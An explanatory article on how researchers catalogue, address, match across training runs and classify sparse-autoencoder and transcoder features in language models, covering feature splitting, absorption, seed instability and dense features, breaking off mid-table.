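# How to catalogue and name the features and circuits found inside neural networks

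## Features, circuits and the labelling problem

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. People design the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the network's internal computations, try to work this out afterwards. They split the network into parts, determine what each part responds to and does, and trace how the parts combine. Current methods yield millions of parts, so anyone who wants to reuse or check a finding needs a catalogue that gives each part an address, a description and some evidence for the description.

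Most of this work concerns language models built as transformers. Such a model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. The numbers that a text produces at a given place in the network are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights learned in training stay fixed. A neuron is one position in an MLP's list of activations, and the obvious plan for a catalogue is to give each neuron an entry.

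### Neurons with several meanings

That plan fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle shape that cats and cars share. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

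This is called polysemanticity, and it is a bigger problem for cataloguing connections than for cataloguing individual neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own direction, spread over many neurons, and only a few features are present at a time, the network can usually separate them. Each neuron then contributes to many features, so it looks polysemantic.

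Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains unproven in large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't establish it, because they can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, four situations A, B, C and D are equally likely, each calls for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, even though nothing here is in superposition.

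### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Each direction is a feature (some papers say "latent"), and the stock is a dictionary. Write x for the activation vector. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix with one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

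x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Designers usually fix every direction at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the activity penalty by halving each f and doubling each d, without making the features any sparser.

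Suppose a layer has two activations and a dictionary of three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of W are the same three vectors, and the offsets are zero. If x = (−3, 4), the three rows give −3, 5 and −1.4, and ReLU leaves f = (0, 5, 0). The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), so one active feature with a strength of 5 exactly reproduces two activations that meant little separately.

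The same example shows that three features fit into two dimensions only if they are sparse, meaning that they rarely occur together. If feature 1 is present at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 5, then x = (−2, 4). The rows now give −2, 4.4 and −2, so f = (0, 4.4, 0). Feature 1 is lost, and the reconstruction is (−2.64, 3.52), with a squared error of 0.64.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

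### The working vocabulary

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE only re-describes a state. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature read at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains that per-layer transcoders tend to find the same feature again at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent that feature once, which helps avoid duplicate entries in a catalogue.

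Promoted tokens are the output words that a feature makes more likely. In its final step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and adding a feature's direction to the activations raises some scores and lowers others. Feature displays usually list the tokens whose scores rise and fall the most, next to the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

Ablation means setting a feature to zero, running the rest of the model as usual, and recording what changes in the output. If nothing changes, either the feature was active without affecting that output, or something else made up for its absence.

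Steering means forcing a feature to some other chosen value. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open-source library of that name, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. The researchers then multiplied the features they had labelled "Texas" by −4 and set the features for California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087.

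A circuit is a set of units (neurons, features, attention heads) and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea with image features, such as a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. Barez and colleagues note that the word now refers both to the components that carry out a whole task over a dataset, such as comparing numbers, and to the features behind the model's answer to a single prompt.

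An attribution graph describes one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and "error nodes" for the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each link is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another. Hanna and colleagues use a method from earlier work at Anthropic that holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Everything left between features is then linear, so they can compute the weights exactly. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. It may also miss the mechanism altogether if much of the influence flows through error nodes.

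Even a pruned graph has too many nodes to read one by one. The graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) had around 585 features under light pruning and 40 to 80 under heavy pruning. Researchers therefore group features with similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example.

### The size of the job

Hanna and colleagues released a cross-layer transcoder dictionary of 2.5 million features for a single model, Gemma-2-2B, or about 98,000 for each of its 26 layers. The *circuit-tracer* package also lists a dictionary of 426,000 features for the same model. The number of features reflects the dictionary size somebody chose, so it should not be read as a count of the concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing and testing features, offers search over 50 million features and other vectors. That appears to be an undercount,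 since Neuronpedia has separately announced more than 64 million for ten models of Google's Gemma 3 family.

If a person needs ten minutes per feature to read its strongest examples, glance at its promoted tokens and write a sentence, labelling 2.5 million features takes 25 million minutes, or about 417,000 hours. That is 208 years for one reader working 2,000 hours a year. Ten minutes is a guess, and a low one for careful work, since Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that one family of neurons detects curves. Even at one minute per feature, the job would take about 21 years.

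Training can produce features much faster than people can read them. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports training a dictionary with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The model has 16 layers, so the dictionary has a little over a million features. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 175,000 hours.

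### Four questions in one label

Handing the reading to a language model removes the time problem and exposes another one. Feature 12541 in a layer-25 transcoder dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has two machine-written descriptions on Neuronpedia, both from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, under two different procedures. One is "a jumble of mostly Russian words, perhaps related to greetings and categories". The other is "scientific research". Perhaps one of them is simply wrong, or both are. It's also possible that both are fair, if one fits the text that activates the feature and the other fits the words it promotes. Nothing in the wording settles this, because a label tends to merge four questions:

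- Which unit is this? The answer is an identifier: Gemma-2-2B, layer 25, this transcoder dictionary, index 12541. It has no meaning beyond the address, and it stays correct even if every description attached to it is wrong.
- What kind of unit is it? It may be a neuron, a feature, an attention head or a group of these. Among features, some are best described by the text that activates them (input features) and others by the tokens they make more likely (output features).
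- What activates it? The evidence is a range of texts with the feature's strength on each token, including texts where it stays at zero.
- What does it do? Promoted tokens give a hint, and ablation and steering give a test.

Bricken and colleagues wanted a useful decomposition to provide separate accounts of when a feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and they wanted the two accounts to be consistent. They could use the effects as an independent check because the autoencoder is not trained on them.

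A bare name like "Austin" leaves out all of this. It could belong to a feature that is active on mentions of the city, or to one that pushes the model to produce the word next, perhaps in a sentence that hasn't mentioned Austin. Patel and colleagues had their language model label output features in the form "say X". A reader can tell from "say Austin" what kind of feature it is and roughly what it does, but not what activates it.

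### What counts as a feature

Researchers also use the word "feature" in different senses, and what a correct label must describe depends on which sense they mean.

In one sense, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Barez and colleagues define it along these lines, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and matters causally to it. On this definition, a label is correct if the concept it names predicts when the feature is active, and if raising or suppressing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. A model may represent the same concept with several such structures. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a direction that steers the model towards or away from refusing a request may be only one of them.

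A stricter definition treats features as the basic variables in the model's own algorithm. Olah and colleagues called features "the fundamental unit of neural networks", and labelled the claim speculative. By this standard, a label can predict every activation and still be wrong. Suppose a layer represents French text and questions along two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. An autoencoder can represent a French question with two features at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single "French question" feature that points halfway between them, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room. The label "French question" would then predict exactly when that feature is active, even if every later layer reads language and sentence type separately.

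In the most modest sense, the one used in the equations, a feature is whatever the dictionary returns. Hanna and colleagues use the word this way, for each dimension of the sparse vector. A label then only has to describe how that direction behaves, whether or not the model uses it, and training a dictionary again on the same model may not produce the same direction. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the recurrence of similar features across models pointed to something beyond any single model. A catalogue almost has to start from the modest sense, since its entries come from the training run. Reading a label as a property the model represents also requires intervention results, and reading it as a step in the model's algorithm further requires a reason to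 prefer this dictionary's way of dividing up the activations over its rivals.

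## Giving each unit a stable identifier

Each unit needs an identifier separate from its name. The same name may fit two features, researchers revise names when they get new evidence, and some units, such as the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, have no fitting name.

### The schemes in use

| Identifier | Unit | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 4e:55 | neuron in InceptionV1 | layer 4e, channel 55 |
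| 9.6 | attention head in GPT-2 Small | layer 9, head 6 |
| A/1/2357 | feature | transformer A, training run 1, feature 2357 |
| A/neurons/32 | neuron | transformer A, neuron 32 |
| gpt2-small/0-res-jb/0 | feature on Neuronpedia | model, layer and dictionary, index |

Olah and colleagues identify a unit by its layer and channel, where a channel is one neuron repeated at every position in the image. They leave out the model, which is fine as long as everyone is discussing InceptionV1.

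Papers on attention heads usually give the layer and the head. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, reproduce a diagram of the heads that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The diagram puts heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 under the role name "Name Mover Heads", and eight others under "Backup Name Mover Heads". If somebody later shows that one of the backup heads does something else, its role name changes and its address doesn't. (The dot is not a decimal point. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 are both in the diagram, and a spreadsheet that reads them as numbers will merge them.)

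Features need one more part, because people can train any number of dictionaries on the same layer. Bricken and colleagues put the training run in the middle of the address, as in A/1/2357. Neuronpedia's gpt2-small/0-res-jb/0 works the same way:

- "gpt2-small" is the model.
- "0-res-jb" is the dictionary. The 0 is the layer, "res" stands for the residual stream (the running list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to), and "jb" marks a set of dictionaries trained by the researcher Joseph Bloom.
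- The last 0 is the feature's index in that dictionary.

The part of the identifier that names the dictionary has to be exact. Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma models, includes several for the same layer with the same number of features. They differ in L0, the average number of features active on a token. "Gemma-2-2B, layer 3, feature 6510" could therefore refer to several unrelated features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) specifies its feature as layer 3, width 16k, L0 59, index 6510.

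A feature's index is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering a dictionary's features in the same way in the encoder and decoder leaves its function unchanged. Feature 6510 in one dictionary therefore has no particular relation to feature 6510 in another. Neuron numbers are arbitrary too, but everyone who studies GPT-2 Small downloads the same neurons. They may use different dictionaries, which may divide up the same activations quite differently.

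### One feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same layer. The smallest had one feature, A/0/45, for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The next had three base64 features, which together covered roughly the same text. A/1/2357 responded more to letters and A/1/2364 more to digits. The third, A/1/1544, had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that its strongest examples decoded to readable text. The largest dictionary had many more base64 features. This division of one feature into several as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting.

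The pieces also had slightly different effects. The digit feature promoted digits much less than the letter feature did, probably because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that something else comes next.

Bricken and colleagues found that features merge as well as split, so splitting doesn't produce a tree in which each feature of the small dictionary is the parent of a few in the large one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, attribute the merging to the sparsity penalty. As with "French question", a large dictionary can use one active feature instead of two by combining "blue" and "square" into "blue square", although the combination adds no information.

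The general feature may also disappear. *Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates splitting with a dictionary that has separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. A search of that dictionary's catalogue for "punctuation" will find only the narrower features, even if the model itself represents punctuation in general.

### A general feature with holes

Splitting is easier to notice than feature absorption because the pieces have recognisable descriptions. In absorption, the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken over its role there.

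Chanin and colleagues found this with a spelling task in which Gemma-2-2B gives the first letter of a word. Feature 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

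To find where the S information had gone, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to recognise words starting with S. Feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. That was about a fifth of feature 6510's value, but feature 1085 was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly as much to the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it affected the spelling far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the part of feature 1085 that lay along the probe's direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

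Their toy model shows why this happens. They generated data from four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, a four-feature SAE recovered all of them. They then made one rare feature occur only when the common one did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The SAE's version of the common feature switched off whenever the rare one was present, and the direction for the rare one became the sum of the two. When both features are present, this reconstructs the data just as well with one active feature instead of two.

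In real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly while every first-letter feature was inactive. They counted a case as absorption if ablating one feature affected the spelling much more than ablating any other, and that feature pointed slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several features share the absorption. It also covers only first letters in layers up to 17 of Gemma-2-2B, so a cataloguer can't use it to estimate how often a feature for, say, deception fails to activate when it should.

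Bricken and colleagues had already seen something similar with their Arabic-script feature, A/1/3450. It was inactive on the prefix "al-" in five examples, and another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. In both cases, a description of the general feature is misleading unless its entry also refers to the specific one.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Even if everyone agreed on a dictionary size, they wouldn't get the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The researchers paired up the features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and called a feature shared if it got the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By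 this test, 42% of the features were shared. The share fell to 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When they used nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of these unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of whether the description distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, yet the feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. The seed could therefore determine whether a catalogue has an entry for this feature.

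Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that the field should prioritise feature consistency, report a more encouraging result. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, keeping only the k strongest features on each token. After the best one-to-one pairing of features from two runs, the average cosine similarity between paired features was about 0.80.

The 0.80 and the 42% conflict less than they seem to, because the first is an average similarity and the second is a pass rate under a strict double criterion. Song and colleagues also used half as many features, read the residual stream instead of an MLP, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. So 0.80 is probably closer to a best case than to what a cataloguer should expect from an off-the-shelf dictionary.

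The breakdown by frequency is more useful for a catalogue than the average similarity. The rarest features, active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, had a mean similarity of 0.514 with their partners, compared with 0.964 for the most common features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in the seed. They recorded how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95 with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Their average effect is small, but one of them could still matter on some rare kind of text,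 and a safety researcher may care about those texts.

The type of SAE also affects consistency, but results conflict on which type is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the highest consistency from TopK and its variant BatchTopK. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with ReLU and an activity penalty were more stable than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, reporting 81% stable features for ReLU at a similar sparsity, but their ReLU dictionary explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement, because ReLU dictionaries in the 2025 position paper had many rarely active features, which lowered their mean consistency.

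Features can fail to reappear from one run to the next when many of their directions are crowded into a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 were confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. With so many directions in one plane, a dictionary can divide it up in several ways that reconstruct the data about equally well. The experiment does not show that crowding causes all the instability in real models.

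Recurrence across seeds is still worth recording, because a good description can't replace it. When the same researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, but their descriptions could still score well. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is correct, though. Absorption follows from the training objective, so two runs could easily produce features that miss the same cases.

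### Whether one dictionary is the right one

Finding the right dictionary might solve these problems, if there is one. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down further). The results from different random seeds are evidence against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

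One experiment tested whether a 768-feature dictionary for GPT-2 Small was complete by adding features to it, one at a time, from a 1,536-feature dictionary for the same layer. The reconstruction improved when a feature brought new information and got worse when the small dictionary already had that information, because the sum then included it twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the small dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, and 657 of the 1,536 had no close counterpart there. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity of around 0.3. The small dictionary had therefore missed some features entirely, as well as merging others.

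One experiment tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E and a few others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something that the simpler directions don't capture. The experiment therefore shows only that large-dictionary features are partly composite.

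Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Song and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that a merely useful decomposition becomes much more useful if its parts are demonstrably stable. Both can be right for a catalogue, because it needs features that other people can find again, which is a weaker requirement than features that are uniquely correct.

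### Matching entries across dictionaries

Reusing feature descriptions from one dictionary in another requires first deciding which features correspond. That means choosing a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing features.

The measure that takes the least compute is the cosine between decoder directions, which needs only the two dictionaries and no text. Leask and colleagues compared it with the similarity of the features' activations on real text and found close agreement for cosines above 0.5 (an R² of 0.87). It only works within one model, at one place in the network, because the numbers in another model's activations don't correspond to the same things.

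Activation correlation can match features across models. Bricken and colleagues ran two separately trained transformers on the same 41 million tokens and correlated their features' activations. The Arabic-script features A/1/3450 and B/1/1334 had a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This measure doesn't account for a feature's effect on the model's output. A/1/3949 and B/1/3321 both respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of output tokens are negatively correlated. The researchers think most of this disagreement is noise on tokens that were already implausible, since both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next. Still, a catalogue should record which measure produced a match.

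The simplest pairing rule is to give every feature its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features share a neighbour. One-to-one assignment instead uses each feature at most once and picks the pairing with the highest average similarity:

average similarity = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|, summed over the n matched pairs

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. The choice of rule matters a great deal when the two runs differ in size, but hardly matters when they are the same size. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules gave almost identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

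Suppose an old dictionary has a feature for words starting with L at (1, 0, 0) and one for digits at (0, 0, 1), where the coordinates give each feature's direction. A larger new dictionary has three features: capital L at (0.8, 0.6, 0), lowercase l at (0.8, −0.6, 0), and digits at (0, 0, 1). The threshold for a match is 0.7.

| New feature | Cosine with old "L" | Cosine with old "digits" | Nearest neighbour | One-to-one |
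|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital L | 0.8 | 0 | old "L" | old "L" |
| small l | 0.8 | 0 | old "L" | none |
| digits | 0 | 1 | old "digits" | old "digits" |

Nearest-neighbour matching links both L features to the old one. One-to-one assignment can link only one of them, and the choice is arbitrary because their cosines are equal. In the table, small l is left unmatched, so it looks like a new discovery, while capital L inherits the old description, which is too broad for it. The average similarity of the matched pairs is still (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, so the summary score does not reveal the problem.

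Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on the direction of the search. Starting from the old "L", it returns only one of the two new features, so a cataloguer should search in both directions. With a threshold of 0.85, both L features would count as new. Leask and colleagues used exploratory analysis to choose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, which suggests that no single threshold will suit every collection.

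Chanin and colleagues found this kind of split in a layer-0 dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, with feature 7657 for tokens starting with a capital L and feature 7112 for those starting with a lowercase one. They detected it by checking whether a classifier that used both features did clearly better than a classifier that used one.

### What a cataloguer can do

The simplest policy is to freeze one reference dictionary per model and location, and describe only that. Each address then keeps its meaning, and everyone's labels refer to the same features, but the catalogue inherits any gaps in the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, which makes it a better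 candidate for freezing than a dictionary from an arbitrary single run. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report the share of duplicate features and the stability across seeds for any dictionary, and present its features as one valid approximate decomposition.

Freezing doesn't help people who already use other dictionaries, but a catalogue can store cross-links between addresses for them, each with its measure, value and direction. A link should also give the relation, since "same", "broader than" and "absorbs" support different conclusions. The stronger the link, the more of a description can be copied across it. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged only 4.12, so copying descriptions across these weaker links would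 often produce wrong entries.

A more ambitious policy is to catalogue clusters of features. Leask and colleagues connect every pair of features above the threshold and treat each connected group as a family, which in the example contains the old "L" and both new ones. This handles splits and merges. It also suits unstable features, because the region they share is more reproducible than any direction in it. But a family can include features that have little in common. Capital L and small l have a cosine of 0.28 and are in the same family only because both are connected to the old "L". Adding another dictionary can also join two families or change their members, so the stability of a family's identifier depends on its version history.

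For that reason, it seems safest to keep the dictionary-level address as the permanent identifier and treat cross-links and families as revisable claims about the unit it identifies.

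## Sorting features into kinds

An address helps people who already know which feature they want. To find every feature that makes a model more likely to refuse, or to filter out every feature that only reacts to punctuation, people need the catalogue to record each feature's kind. Researchers sort features by what activates them, what they promote, how often they are active and several other properties, each of which helps with different searches.

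### The neuron groups of InceptionV1

The fullest worked classification predates today's sparse autoencoders. In 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into groups that detect similar things. A group might contain a dozen neurons that detect the same shape at different angles or in different colours. The whole network has around 10,000 neurons, which contributors to the online journal Distill considered few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

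The team judged similarity by eye, looking at images optimised to excite a neuron, real images that excited it, and its weights from the previous layer and to the next. They spent only a few minutes on some neurons. Others became the subject of whole articles, such as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), on neurons that respond where fine detail on one side meets coarse detail on the other. Looking closely sometimes corrected what a simple correlation suggested. For example, one neuron correlated best with cats but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

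Deeper layers have more groups. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the first layer's neurons fall into two groups, one for lines and one for contrasting colours, while the fifth layer has over a dozen groups. The fifth layer also has many neurons that fit none of them. Some seemed to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to much else, and the team reported these as hard to categorise.

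The team called the groups ad hoc. They suspected some were real, considered many others merely convenient, and left open whether a better taxonomy exists. Gorton (2024) later applied SAEs to the same layers and found curve detectors missing from the neuron groups, so even one of the best-studied groups was an incomplete list of features.

Catalogues of language-model features, which run to millions of entries, have to rely on properties that a program, or another language model, can assess.

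### What activates a feature and what it promotes

A description of the text that activates a feature may be a poor guide to its effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured the difference by generating descriptions in three ways:

- MaxAct gives an explainer model the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
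- VocabProj treats the feature's direction v as if it were the model's final state, and computes w = W · LayerNorm(v), where W is the matrix that turns a final state into one score per token. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange forces the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

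The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the feature and, separately, two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of generated texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

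Across about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, MaxAct did better on the input test and the other two methods did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41 cases the two were similar. In 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. A similar case is a feature they found that is active on sentences about business and finance and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

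Every feature therefore has both an input side and an output side, and the tag "input feature" or "output feature" only marks which side is more informative. An entry should describe both sides anyway, because building a detector requires the input description and steering the model requires the output description. The two tests could help set the tag, but the input test is lenient, since any difference between the two averages counts. The output methods also depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for a feature that tracks, say, position in the text.

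### Words and concepts

Some features respond to a particular word or spelling, and others to an idea that many words can express. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a rule for telling them apart, which a language model applies to ten strong activations of each feature:

- Level 1 means that a single surface rule, such as an exact token, a fixed phrase or a piece of punctuation, explains at least eight of the ten.
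- Level 2 means that one concept is the best explanation for at least six. The feature counts as conceptual only if no surface rule would suffice.
- Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers six.

By this rule, a feature active only on the word "doctor" is at level 1, while a feature whose examples include "surgeon", "clinic" and "diagnosis" is probably at level 2.

This tag is useful mainly for filtering. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches one layer's public dictionary for feature descriptions containing "the" and lists at least 15 features that activate specifically on that word. Word-bound features can be very common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), 30% to 78% of the features examined, depending on the model and data, had more than half their total activation on just 30 tokens.

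### Dead, rare and dense features

A dead feature is one that nobody has seen active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that dead features made up as much as 29% of some Gemma-2 dictionaries. They tried to activate a sample of 1,850 with prompts based on the features' output descriptions and associated tokens. This worked for 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLP layers. In nearly three-quarters of the successes, the prompt was just the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token. "Dead" therefore means "never active on the text tested", so the catalogue should record which text that was.

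Another problem is that most rare features may be missing from the dictionary. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah notes that a dictionary of 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model also had information about individual coffee shops and intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model might have a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Olah calls these unseen features "dark matter". The estimate assumes that each of these places has its own feature, which nobody has shown.

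Dense features are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give evidence that these features reflect something in the model, although they look like a training fault because an SAE is supposed to be sparse. The researchers removed the directions spanned by the dense features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect.

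Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't be negative, so if the model stores a quantity that can be +3 or −3 along some direction, the dictionary needs one feature for each sign. Sun and colleagues measure this with

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a feature's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. For an opposite pair both cosines are near −1, so the product is near 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A catalogue should link such pairs, since their two entries describe one quantity.

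Sun and colleagues sort dense features into six classes:

| Class | What the features track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | the idea currently under discussion | long runs of activation, plus steering |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | geometry; ablating some changes how uncertain the model is |
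| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it |
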